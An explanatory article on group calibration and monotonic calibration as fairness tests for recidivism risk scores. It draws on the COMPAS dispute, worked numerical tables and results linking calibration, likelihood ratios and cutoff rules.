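# Group calibration and monotonic calibration as fairness criteria for recidivism risk scores

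## Recidivism risk scores and the dispute over racial bias in COMPAS

A recidivism risk score rates how likely a person accused or convicted of a crime is to offend again, with higher numbers meaning greater risk. A formula calculates the score from facts such as age and criminal record, and a judge, parole board or supervising officer weighs it with other information when deciding what happens to the person. These decisions affect people's liberty, and recorded reoffending rates differ between racial groups and between the sexes, so researchers have proposed many tests of whether a score is fair. One test, group calibration, requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whatever group they belong to. Monotonic calibration is a more basic requirement that higher scores go with higher reoffending rates. Much of the research on such tests followed a 2016 dispute over COMPAS,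 a commercial tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, used before trial.

### Who uses risk scores, and what the scores look like

Statistical risk assessment in American criminal justice goes back to parole decisions in the 1920s. The US Department of Justice's *Risk Assessment Landscape*, a state-by-state chart of practice, lists six points at which agencies now use such tools: before trial, in jail, in prison, at release, on parole and on probation. The tools inform decisions about release, detention and supervision before trial, and about parole at release. At the other four points they mostly help staff plan programmes and, for people on parole or probation, set levels of supervision.

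Pennsylvania and Virginia have statutes that permit the use of risk scores in sentencing so long as the sentence stays within accepted guidelines, according to Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Scores have still played only a minor role in sentencing. In *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) connect this with a common principle of American criminal justice, that people should be punished for crimes they have already committed. The federal courts have their own tool for people under supervision after conviction. It is meant to direct efforts at reducing risk, so a high score can bring extra help instead of a penalty.

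COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) was a product of the company Northpointe. Most defendants booked into jail in Broward County answered a questionnaire, and the software used a secret formula to turn their answers into scores from 1 to 10. These scores are usually called deciles because they nominally mark tenths of a reference population. Northpointe labeled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium, and 8 to 10 high.

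The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which is public and much simpler. It uses nine facts about a defendant's age, criminal history, current charge and past court attendance, and a published table gives the points for each. The total for the risk of a new arrest runs from 0 to 13. A table in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) converts this total to a scale from 1 to 6, on which 0 becomes 1 and anything from 9 to 13 becomes 6. Judges in Kentucky, however, got the raw total along with a low, medium or high category. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted the PSA statewide, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, and American jurisdictions run hundreds of thousands of these assessments a year.

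A score can also be a probability. Wang and colleagues trained models that output a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that a person will reoffend. Deciles and points totals don't naturally read this way. For example, a reader cannot tell from a COMPAS score of 7 alone what share of people with that score will reoffend.

### Outcomes, base rates and two kinds of error

S is the score, G is the group (such as race or sex), and Y is the outcome, which is 1 if the person reoffends within a set period and 0 if not. Researchers measure Y from official records because they cannot observe offending itself. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the technical companion to the news story that began the dispute, counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and failures to appear in court. For Kentucky, Wang and colleagues counted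 only charges that later led to a conviction, because a model that predicts arrests may partly predict where the police are.

A group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1. It depends on the place and on how Y is defined. In the data that Wang and colleagues used, the two-year base rate was 45.5 per cent in Broward County, where any new charge counted, and 20.4 per cent in Kentucky, where only convictions counted.

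P(Y = 1 | S = s) is the conditional probability that a person reoffends given a score of s. Researchers estimate it as the share of people with that score who reoffended. P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) is the same probability for members of group g.

Turning a risk score into a yes-or-no label requires a cutoff, above which everyone is labeled high-risk. A false positive is a person labeled high-risk who does not reoffend, and the false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders labeled high-risk, P(S > cutoff | Y = 0). A false negative is a person labeled low-risk who does reoffend, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders labeled low-risk, P(S ≤ cutoff | Y = 1). Both rates are conditional on whether people reoffended, whereas a court starts with the label and has to judge whether the person will reoffend. Most of the dispute over COMPAS stems from this difference.

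ProPublica put the cutoff between 4 and 5, so that medium and high scores both counted as high-risk, and published these counts for Broward County:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, score 1–4 | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, score 5–10 | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, score 1–4 | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, score 5–10 | 1,369 | 505 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

The base rates are 51 per cent for Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39 per cent for white defendants (966 of 2,454). The exact counts warrant some caution because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica made a data-processing error in building its two-year datasets.

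### The 2016 dispute

ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, published its story in May 2016. Its reporters had used a public records request to obtain the COMPAS scores of everyone Broward County scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the people scored before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to later criminal records. Their main finding was that COMPAS more often overestimated the risk of Black defendants and underestimated that of white defendants. Among defendants who were not rearrested, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants had a high-risk label, a false positive rate of 45 per cent, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants, or 23 per cent. The false negative rates were 28 per cent for Black defendants and 48 per cent for white defendants.

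Northpointe replied by using the same counts to calculate a different fraction, the share of defendants labelled high-risk who were rearrested. This was 63 per cent for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants, so the label carried about the same information for both. ProPublica did not contest this. It had published both percentages in its original analysis, and in its answer to the company it put the figure at about 60 per cent for each race. The dispute was about which fraction measures bias.

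In a second reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (September 2016), the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp tested the scores themselves for bias. They used the standard from educational and psychological testing, under which a test is biased if the same score predicts different results for different groups. They fitted a regression that predicted rearrest from the COMPAS decile, age and sex, then added race, and then added a term that let the effect of the score vary by race. Neither addition made a statistically significant difference, and they concluded that a given score corresponded to roughly the same likelihood of rearrest for Black and white defendants.

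Flores and colleagues also objected to the cutoff, because ProPublica had combined the middle and top of COMPAS's three bands. When they counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high-risk, the false positive rates fell to 14 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants. This is a weak answer to the charge of bias, because the ratio between the rates grew from about two to nearly three, as ProPublica had also reported when it tried the stricter cutoff. Flores and colleagues had a stronger complaint about the population. Northpointe had developed these scales for people under supervision after conviction, but Broward County was applying them to people awaiting trial, so the complaint applies to the county as much as to the journalists.

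A weaker part of ProPublica's case is a model its reporters fitted to the COMPAS scores, in which Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age, sex, criminal history and later record. Wang and colleagues argue that this does not show that the score depends on race. An outside model of a score can depend on race even when the score does not, for instance if the model gets the effect of age wrong. They add that even a model using only age gives a similar disparity in false positives and false negatives. The unequal error rates in the table are real, but they do not show that the formula includes race.

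Ten years later, the usual verdict is that both sides were right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that they were measuring different things, and that the two measures cannot both be equal across groups when base rates differ. Chouldechova had proved a precise version of this by early 2017.

### Tests for decisions and tests for scores

Most proposed fairness criteria apply to decisions. Statistical parity, for example, requires a court to detain the same share of each group, and predictive equality requires equal false positive rates. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) defines both and notes that the dominant criterion for risk scores is calibration.

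A criterion for decisions is hard to apply to a score because a score has no error rate until someone picks a cutoff. A scale from 1 to 10 can be cut in nine places, and each cut gives its own pair of error rates, as the move from 45 and 23 per cent to 14 and 5 per cent shows. Often someone other than the toolmaker chooses the cutoff. The PSA, for example, comes with no recommendation to release or detain. Local officials write their own table matching scores to conditions of release, and the judge may depart from it. Two counties could therefore use the same score and have quite different error rates.

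This is a good reason not to treat error rates as a property of the score alone, but a weaker reason to ignore them. Courts do see scores grouped into bands, and ProPublica took its cutoff from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, according to which medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies than low ones. Chouldechova also computed the error rates at every cutoff, and the imbalance in COMPAS persisted across the range.

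Wang and colleagues wanted fairness criteria that could be applied to a graded score without a cutoff. This ruled out most of the criteria in the literature, and they set aside three of those that remained.

- *Fairness through unawareness* requires that a model not use race or another sensitive attribute as an input. Other inputs can stand in for the missing one, so a model may meet this requirement and still learn the association between race and rearrest.
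- *Individual fairness* requires similar scores for similar people. Somebody must first define how similar two defendants are, and Wang and colleagues regarded that choice as subjective and outside the scope of their study.
- *Balance for the positive and negative class* requires that the people who reoffend have the same average score in each group, and likewise the people who do not. It is the nearest thing to equal error rates that needs no cutoff.

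Their argument against the third test is based on prior offences. If people with more priors reoffend more often, a sensible model gives them higher scores. If Black defendants also have more priors on average, then Black defendants who do not reoffend will tend to have higher scores than white defendants who do not, and the model fails the test. Whether this is a fault in the model depends on whether the record of priors is racially biased, for instance through policing, and Wang and colleagues declined to settle that.

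It is reasonable not to take a position on whether policing distorts the count of prior arrests, but the same problem affects calibration. Testing calibration against recorded rearrests assumes those records are accurate, and if policing distorts the count of prior arrests, it may also distort the count of later ones. Choosing between the criteria partly means deciding which records to trust.

The two criteria selected were calibration, in both its group and monotonic forms, and an equal AUC in each group, which Wang and colleagues adapted from an older requirement of equal accuracy.

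AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots correct high-risk labels against false ones as the cutoff changes. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, counting a tie as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every reoffender scored higher than every non-reoffender. Flores and colleagues cite benchmarks of 0.56, 0.64 and 0.71 for small, medium and large predictive effects. For COMPAS, they found an AUC of 0.69 among white defendants and 0.70 among Black defendants, a difference that was not statistically significant.

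The table of counts is enough for a rough calculation of the AUC, with "low" and "high" as the only two scores. Among Black defendants, 72 per cent of reoffenders and 45 per cent of non-reoffenders were labelled high. A random reoffender therefore scores higher than a random non-reoffender 40 per cent of the time (0.72 × 0.55) and ties 48 per cent of the time. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.40 + 0.24 = 0.64. Among white defendants the percentages are 52 and 23, and the AUC is again 0.64. The counts that gave ProPublica its twofold gap in false positives therefore show almost no gap in AUC.

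Another reason equal AUC is a weak requirement is that it depends only on the order of scores within each group. If Northpointe had added three points to every Black defendant's score, the order within each group and both AUCs would have stayed the same, but a Black defendant with a 7 would have had the same risk as one with a 4 before the change.

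## Group calibration: the same score means the same risk in every group

Adding three points to every Black defendant's score would break group calibration. A score is group-calibrated if, for every value s and any two groups a and b,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b).

To check this for race, a researcher takes everyone with a score of 7, splits them by race, and sees whether the same share of each group reoffended. The researcher then repeats this for every other score. If only one group has anyone with a particular score, no comparison is possible at that score. The literature uses different names for this condition. Chouldechova, who wrote down the same equation, called a score that satisfies it "well-calibrated".

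Statisticians also call this condition *sufficiency* and state it as Y being independent of G given S. This is equivalent to each score having the same reoffending rate in every group, because Y is always 0 or 1 and so the rate at a score determines the distribution of Y at that score. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) explains that, once the score is known, group membership is not needed to predict the outcome. If COMPAS were exactly group-calibrated by race, an officer who knew that a defendant had a 7 would learn nothing more about the chance of rearrest from the defendant's race. The officer might still learn something from the defendant's sex, since a score can be group-calibrated by race but not by sex.

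### A worked example

Take two invented groups of 100 people, A and B, in which everyone has a score from 1 to 4.

| Score | Reoffending rate in both groups | People in A | Reoffenders in A | People in B | Reoffenders in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 25 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 2 | 40% | 15 | 6 | 35 | 14 |
| 3 | 60% | 35 | 21 | 15 | 9 |
| 4 | 80% | 25 | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Total | | 100 | 52 | 100 | 48 |

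The score is group-calibrated because, in each row, both groups reoffend at the same rate. The base rates differ, at 52 and 48 per cent, only because group A has more people at score 3 and group B has more at score 2.

Group calibration doesn't depend on the size or order of the scores. Renaming the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 40, 7, 12 and 3, or as four colours, would leave the table group-calibrated, because the same people would still share a label. In general, if f is any one-to-one relabelling, the people with f(S) = f(s) are exactly the people with S = s, so their reoffending rate in each group is unchanged. Researchers can therefore test COMPAS deciles for group calibration even though the deciles are not probabilities.

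The relabelling has to be the same for both groups, so the three-point addition for Black defendants doesn't qualify. It also has to give different scores different labels. If a toolmaker gave everybody in the table the same score, that score would mean a 52 per cent risk in group A and a 48 per cent risk in group B. Merging scores can also hide a difference between groups, and a toolmaker could do this deliberately.

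Toolmakers often get close to group calibration without aiming for it. According to *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, training without a fairness constraint favours group calibration over other fairness criteria, and as a result the model violates others, including equal error rates. However, Benger and Ligett proved in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) that full sufficiency may be impossible when the data do not fully encode the group. Suppose men reoffend more often than women with identical records. A score calculated from the record alone gives a man and a woman with the same record the same number, although their risks differ. Leaving a sensitive attribute out of the model, as fairness through unawareness requires, can therefore hinder group calibration.

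### Origins in educational testing

The idea is about fifty years older than the dispute over COMPAS. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers in the United States began looking for ways to measure whether tests for college admission and employment discriminated by race. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) credits Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service with the first quantitative measure of test bias. In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) counted a test as biased for a subgroup if, when it is used to predict what it was designed to predict, "consistent nonzero errors of prediction are made for members of the subgroup".

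Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three racially integrated colleges, identifying students' race from an admissions office, a list of Black students kept by the NAACP, and class photographs. At the two eastern colleges, the regression lines that predicted grades from test scores did not differ significantly between Black and white students. At the third college, in the southwest, the lines did differ, but the prediction was too high for Black students, so Cleary described the test as slightly biased in their favour. Later researchers usually cite the journal article version of this work (Cleary, 1968).

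The usual form of the test, as Aguinis and Culpepper (2023), in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, set it out, fits one equation to both groups:

outcome = b₀ + b₁S + b₂G + b₃SG + error,

where G is 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other. The coefficient b₂ measures the gap between the two groups' lines where S is 0, and b₃ measures the difference in their slopes. If both are zero, a single line fits everyone, and Black and white applicants with the same SAT score have the same predicted grades.

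This remains a standard approach. The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* describes comparing slopes and intercepts as one way to look for predictive bias. According to NCME's *Testing Standards*, three American professional associations have published the *Standards* jointly since 1966. In June 2024 they appointed a committee to revise the 2014 edition. Flores and colleagues tested COMPAS in the same way, using logistic regression because rearrest is a yes-or-no outcome. The two terms they added correspond to b₂ and b₃.

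Cleary's test and group calibration are closely related, but they can give different results because Cleary's test compares fitted lines, whereas group calibration compares the actual rates at each score. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that the two are equivalent when the score and the outcome jointly follow a normal distribution, which is impossible when the outcome is 0 or 1. In the two-group table, the four rates happen to lie on a straight line, so both tests find no bias. If the rates were instead 20, 20, 20 and 80 per cent in both groups, the score would still be group-calibrated, but the best-fitting line would rise by about 17 percentage points per score point in A and 19 in B. The lines would differ only because the two groups have different numbers of people at scores 2 and 3. Cleary's test can also miss a failure of group calibration, since a group might reoffend more than expected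 at one score and less at another and still have the same line as the other group.

The regression test may also miss real differences. Aguinis and Culpepper describe a large simulation from 2010 in which the test was likely to miss differences in slope and to find differences in intercept favouring minority groups where there might be none. If the test behaves similarly with rearrest data, the finding by Flores and colleagues that the effect of the COMPAS score did not vary significantly by race is only modest evidence that the effect did not vary. Comparing rearrest rates at each score is more direct but requires many people at every score.

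By 1971, critics including Robert Thorndike were objecting that Cleary's definition ignored the different false positive and false negative rates that arise when groups have different base rates. ProPublica found essentially the same problem in COMPAS 45 years later. Nancy Cole also objected, in *Bias in Selection*, that if a test predicts less well in one group, choosing applicants by their predicted results sets a relatively higher cutoff for that group. Its members lose out because the test is worse at predicting how they will do.

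These objections came from a disagreement about whether fairness should apply to the test or to its use. Cleary treated bias as a property of the test, which made sense because Cleary's employer produced tests for many colleges and could not know how many applicants each would admit. Thorndike, Cole and Robert Linn treated fairness as a property of how an institution used the test. Group calibration fits Cleary's view, while predictive parity, the criterion Northpointe relied on, fits theirs.

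### Why a cutoff breaks the equality

Predictive parity requires that, among people labelled high-risk at a cutoff, the same share reoffends in each group. Linn introduced an equivalent criterion in 1973 without advocating it. Petersen and Novick considered a stricter version in 1976, which also requires equal reoffending rates among people labelled low-risk. Both versions sound like group calibration, and Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, remark that researchers have confused them. The two-group table shows the difference. It has three possible cutoffs:

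| Scores labelled high-risk | High-risk who reoffend, A | High-risk who reoffend, B | Low-risk who reoffend, A | Low-risk who reoffend, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 of 25 (80%) | 20 of 25 (80%) | 32 of 75 (42.7%) | 28 of 75 (37.3%) |
| 3 and 4 | 41 of 60 (68.3%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 19 of 60 (31.7%) |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 47 of 75 (62.7%) | 43 of 75 (57.3%) | 5 of 25 (20%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |

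With the middle cutoff, 68.3 per cent of people labelled high-risk in A reoffend, compared with 72.5 per cent in B, although in both groups 60 per cent of people who score 3 and 80 per cent of people who score 4 reoffend. The high-risk label covers both scores, so each group's rate is an average of 60 and 80 per cent, weighted by how many people have each score. A's average is lower because 35 of its 60 high-risk people score 3, compared with only 15 of B's 40. Chouldechova shows more generally that whether a group-calibrated score satisfies predictive parity depends on how the scores are distributed within each group.

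The direction of the gap is not a reliable sign of bias in the score either. With the middle cutoff, A's high-risk people reoffend less often than B's, so someone could complain that the label is too harsh on A. With the lowest cutoff, someone could make the same complaint on behalf of B, even though the scores are the same. In the middle row, A also has the lower reoffending rate under both labels but the higher base rate overall, which is possible because more of A's members have the high-risk label.

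Predictive parity does not guarantee group calibration either. Suppose that half of the high-risk people in one group score 3 and reoffend at a rate of 60 per cent, while the other half score 4 and reoffend at a rate of 80 per cent. In another group, the rate is 70 per cent at both scores. High-risk people then reoffend at a rate of 70 per cent in each group, but the rate for people who score 4 is 80 per cent in the first group and 70 per cent in the second.

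The two conditions are equivalent when the score has only two values, "low" and "high", and parity covers both labels. Each label then contains exactly one score, so equal rates under each label are equal rates at each score. Parity for the high-risk label alone is not enough, because the rates for the low-risk label can still differ. In ProPublica's counts, the rearrest rates for the high-risk label were 63 per cent for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants. For the low-risk label they were 35 per cent (532 of 1,522) and 29 per cent (461 of 1,600), a somewhat larger gap.

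### Decision rules that restore predictive parity

If reoffenders have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and non-reoffenders do too, any single cutoff gives both groups the same error rates. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, contrast this with sufficiency, showing that a single cutoff generally violates predictive parity even if every score equals the true probability of reoffending. They give a method for finding the best decision rule that satisfies parity for both labels.

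The method starts with one group. Any rule that labels its members high-risk or low-risk produces two rates: p, the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend, and q, the share of people labelled low-risk who reoffend. These rates define a point on a graph, with p on the horizontal axis and q on the vertical. A rule that assigns labels at random makes both rates equal to the group's base rate, π. The point for a useful rule lies to the right of (π, π) and below it.

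If a rule labels a fraction μ of the group high-risk, the base rate is a weighted average of the two rates:

π = μp + (1 − μ)q.

For a fixed μ, this is the equation of a straight line through the lottery point. The rule that gets furthest along the line labels people in descending order of score until it has labeled the fraction μ. If it can label only some of the people with a given score, it picks among them at random. Doing this for every μ between 0 and 1 traces a curve that marks the limit of what the group's scores allow. Ordinary cutoffs are points on that curve. Mixing the best rule with a lottery gives every point between the curve and the lottery point.

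The second group has its own curve. Predictive parity for both labels requires both groups to be at the same point, so the possible rules lie where the two regions overlap. The most accurate rule is on the edge of the overlap, because for a given number of high-risk labels, a higher p means fewer mistakes. Most points on that edge lie on one group's curve but inside the other group's region. At those points, the other group's rule cannot be a simple cutoff and has to involve some randomness. Benger and Ligett provide an algorithm that follows the edge to find the best point.

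The shared p must be higher than both base rates but no higher than the risk at either group's top score. No value meets both conditions if the riskiest people in one group reoffend less often than the average member of the other. The only way to satisfy sufficiency is then to give everyone in at least one group the same label.

In the two-group table, the best point is where the two curves cross. The most accurate rule at that point labels all of A's 4s and a random 86.4 per cent of A's 3s high-risk. In B, it labels all the 3s and 4s and a random 13.6 per cent of the 2s high-risk. Under this rule, 69.05 per cent of the people labelled high-risk and 30.95 per cent of those labelled low-risk reoffend in both groups. The rule labels 69.05 per cent of people correctly, compared with 70 per cent for the single cutoff that labels 3s and 4s high-risk, so parity adds about one mistake per hundred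 people.

The rule loses little accuracy, but it is hard to defend to the people it affects. By chance, some people in A with a 60 per cent risk avoid the high-risk label and some people in B with a 40 per cent risk get it. The rule makes the label mean the same thing in both groups by treating people with the same score differently.

Baumann and colleagues had found a similar problem for scores that vary continuously. Under their optimal rules for parity of both labels, all but one of the groups contain people who get the label while others in the same group with higher predicted probabilities do not. When parity is required for only one label, the best rule sometimes selects the people with the lowest probabilities in one group. This can happen when parity requires a rate among the people selected that is below the group's base rate. A normal cutoff selects the riskiest people and can only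 produce a rate at or above the base rate, so the rule has to leave out the riskiest people to lower it.

Benger and Ligett also tried their method on the Broward County data. Because COMPAS deciles are not probabilities, they first replaced each decile with its rearrest rate, which they estimated from a fifth of the data with all races combined. They used the rest to estimate how the scores were distributed among white and non-white defendants. The best rule had an accuracy of 67.7 per cent, compared with 68.1 per cent without the parity requirement. It needed almost no randomness and was very close to an ordinary cutoff for each group, labelling white defendants high-risk from a score of 7 and non-white defendants from a score of 6. Of two defendants with a score of 6, only the non-white defendant would therefore be labelled high-risk, even though the method assigns them the same risk.

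## Monotonic calibration: a higher score means a higher risk

Monotonic calibration requires that people with higher scores reoffend more often. Labeling everyone above a cutoff high-risk makes sense only if this is true, and group calibration does not guarantee it. Changing the scores in the two-group table from 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 40, 7, 12 and 3 left the table group-calibrated but gave the highest score to the people least likely to reoffend.

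Researchers have defined it in two ways. Wang and colleagues require that, for any two scores s₁ < s₂,

P(Y = 1 | S = s₁) < P(Y = 1 | S = s₂).

Each rate includes everyone with a given score, regardless of group. The inequality is strict, so the rate must rise with each increase in score.

Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, starts instead from group calibration, which means that every group has the same calibration curve c(s), the reoffending rate at each score. Camp calls the score monotonically calibrated if this shared curve is increasing and not constant. "Increasing" must allow flat stretches here, since otherwise "not constant" would be redundant.

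Neither definition implies the other. Suppose a score of 3 means a 40 per cent risk in one group and a 70 per cent risk in another. The score can still meet the pooled definition, but it fails Camp's because the groups do not share a curve. If the rates at the four scores are 20, 20, 20 and 80 per cent in both groups, the score meets Camp's definition but fails the pooled one, which requires a strict increase. Wang and colleagues also require group calibration as a separate condition, and a score that meets both of their conditions always meets Camp's definition.

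Flat stretches in the risk curve do little harm in practice. If people with a 2 and people with a 3 reoffend equally often, a court loses nothing by treating them alike. It is also hard to check whether risk rises with every step in the score when few people have a given score, because the observed rate then varies by chance. This may be why the observed rate in Kentucky did not keep rising at the top of the raw PSA total, where there were few people. Camp added the requirement of a rising curve to group calibration to exclude degenerate cases, which rarely occur in practice, and needed it for a theorem about error rates.

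### A score that ranks everyone backwards

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives a degenerate case of group calibration, in which the score ranks people in reverse order of risk. Let x stand for everything a decision-maker can see about a person, including race and sex, and let r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x) be the person's true risk. A score equal to r(x) is group-calibrated, because people with a true risk of 30 per cent reoffend at a rate of 30 per cent in every group. The score 1 − r(x) is also group-calibrated, because it only relabels r(x), but it gives a defendant with a 90 per cent risk a score of 0.1 and one with a 10 per cent risk a score of 0.9.

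The same thing happens in the two-group table if we swap score 1 with 4 and score 2 with 3. With the original scores, a court that labels 3s and 4s high-risk flags 100 people across both groups, and 70 of them reoffend. With the reversed scores, it also flags 100 people, but only 30 reoffend.

Requiring an equal AUC in each group does not rule out a reversed score. The AUC in the two-group table is 0.75 in both groups, and reversing the scores makes it 0.25 in both. A reversed score can therefore pass both of the tests that Wang and colleagues use to compare groups and fail only the test for monotonic calibration.

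Nobody is likely to use a fully reversed score, because anyone who looked at its AUC of 0.25 would notice the problem. Smaller reversals are easier to miss. If only 2 and 3 swap places in the two-group table, people with a 2 would reoffend at a rate of 60 per cent and people with a 3 at a rate of 40 per cent. The AUC for everyone together would fall from 0.75 to 0.70, which is about the level that Flores and colleagues found for COMPAS.

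### Pooled and within-group monotonicity

A higher score can also mean a higher risk in the whole population but a lower risk within each group, or the reverse. The table shows how many people reoffend at each value of two invented scores. Each score has only two values, with 100 people at each value.

| | Score X, value 1 | Score X, value 2 | Score Z, value 1 | Score Z, value 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
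| Group A | 5 of 10 (50%) | 36 of 90 (40%) | 45 of 90 (50%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Group B | 18 of 90 (20%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 27 of 90 (30%) |
| Everyone | 23 of 100 (23%) | 37 of 100 (37%) | 47 of 100 (47%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |

With score X, the pooled rate rises from 23 to 37 per cent while the rate in each group falls by 10 points. With score Z, the pooled rate falls from 47 to 33 per cent while the rate in each group rises by 10 points. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

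It happens because the pooled rate is a weighted average,

c(s) = w_A(s) c_A(s) + w_B(s) c_B(s),

where c_A(s) and c_B(s) are the two groups' rates at score s and w_A(s) and w_B(s) are their shares of the people with that score. The pooled rate can change because the groups' rates change or because the mix of people changes. Members of A reoffend 30 points more often than members of B at every value in the table. Under score X, A's share goes from 10 to 90 per cent, which adds 24 points (30 × 0.8) to the pooled rate. The fall inside each group takes away 10, leaving a rise of 14. Under score Z, the same two effects have opposite signs and the pooled rate falls by 14.

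Score X works mainly as a marker of group membership. Its AUC for everyone together is 0.58, which counts as a small predictive effect by the benchmarks that Flores and colleagues cite. Within each group, the score does slightly worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.48 in A and 0.47 in B. An evaluator who looked only at the pooled figures would conclude that the score had some value. But a defendant from A who scored 2 would have good reason to object, because members of A who scored 1 reoffend more often.

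Score Z has a different fault, which could arise if a toolmaker added points to everybody in B, much like the three-point addition to COMPAS scores. It ranks people correctly within each group, so it could help a court that compared members of B only with one another. But a court that used one cutoff for everyone would mostly label members of B high-risk, even though they reoffend less.

Group calibration rules out both reversals. If c_A(s) and c_B(s) are equal at every score s, any weighted average of them has the same value, so the pooled curve and the two group curves are identical, and if one rises, all three do. Camp can therefore refer to a single curve, and Wang and colleagues can check the pooled rate without rechecking each group, if the score also passes their group test.

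Real scores are only approximately group-calibrated, so whether a reversal can occur depends on how much the groups' rates differ at the same score. Suppose there are two groups, that moving up one score raises each group's rate by at least h, and that the groups' rates at any one score differ by at most d. At the lower score, the pooled rate is no higher than the riskier group's rate. At the next score, that group's rate is at least h higher, and the pooled rate is at most d below it. The pooled rate therefore rises by at least h − d, so no reversal can occur when d is smaller than h. In the table, d is 30 points and h is 10. Finer scales give less protection against reversals because their steps are smaller but the gap between groups stays about the same.

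Combining scores into low, medium and high bands preserves monotonic calibration but can break group calibration, as it did in the two-group table. The recidivism rate in a band is an average of the rates at the scores it contains, so if the rates rise from score to score, they also rise from band to band. This holds for everyone together and within each group. A judge who sees only bands can therefore rely on their order even when the same band means a slightly different risk in each group.

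### Why a rising curve justifies a cutoff

Monotonic calibration is also the condition under which a cutoff is the best way to use a score. The connection runs through the likelihood ratio, which compares how common a score is among reoffenders and among non-reoffenders:

LR(s) = P(S = s | Y = 1) / P(S = s | Y = 0).

By Bayes' theorem, if π is the base rate, the odds of reoffending at score s are

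c(s) / (1 − c(s)) = LR(s) × π / (1 − π).

The factor π / (1 − π) is the same for every score, and c / (1 − c) increases with c. The reoffending rate therefore rises with the score exactly when the likelihood ratio does. Camp's theorem uses a different ratio, which compares two groups instead of reoffenders and non-reoffenders.

The two groups in the worked example together contain 100 reoffenders and 100 non-reoffenders:

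| Score | Reoffenders | Non-reoffenders | Likelihood ratio | Reoffending rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 4 | 80% |

The AUC is the area under the ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve. The curve starts at (0, 0), where nobody has the high-risk label. Labelling the 4s high-risk adds 40 per cent of reoffenders and 10 per cent of non-reoffenders, which moves the curve up by 0.4 and right by 0.1, to (0.1, 0.4), along a line with a slope of 4. Adding the 3s moves it to (0.3, 0.7) with a slope of 1.5. Adding the 2s moves it to (0.6, 0.9) with a slope of 0.67, and adding the 1s moves it to (1, 1) with a slope of 0.25.

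Each slope is the likelihood ratio of the score that has just joined the high-risk group. If the ratio rises with the score, the curve gets less steep as the cutoff comes down, which makes it concave. Gneiting and Vogel (2021) state in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves* that three conditions are equivalent for both continuous and discrete scores: the ROC curve is concave, the likelihood ratio never falls as the score rises, and the event probability never falls either. For the link between the curve and the ratio, they rely on a proof by Mösching and Dümbgen in *Estimation of a Likelihood Ratio Ordered Family of Distributions* (2020). All three conditions allow flat stretches, so they match Camp's version of "increasing".

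The last step is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about decisions. Giving the label to everyone whose likelihood ratio exceeds some threshold catches the largest possible share of reoffenders for a given false positive rate. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a suitable threshold also minimises the overall share of mistakes, and minimises the expected loss however the two kinds of error are weighted. If the likelihood ratio rises with the score, the people above a threshold on the ratio are the people above a cutoff on the score, so no rule based on the score alone can do better than a cutoff.

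Corbett-Davies and Goel reach the same kind of rule by weighing costs and benefits. Suppose detaining a person costs d and preventing a crime is worth b. Detaining someone with risk r then has an expected value of rb − d, and releasing them has a value of zero, so detention is worthwhile when r is at least d/b. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detention, the court should detain people with a risk of at least 50 per cent. The argument assumes that d and b are the same for everyone and that the court cares only about expected values. They note that either assumption may fail.

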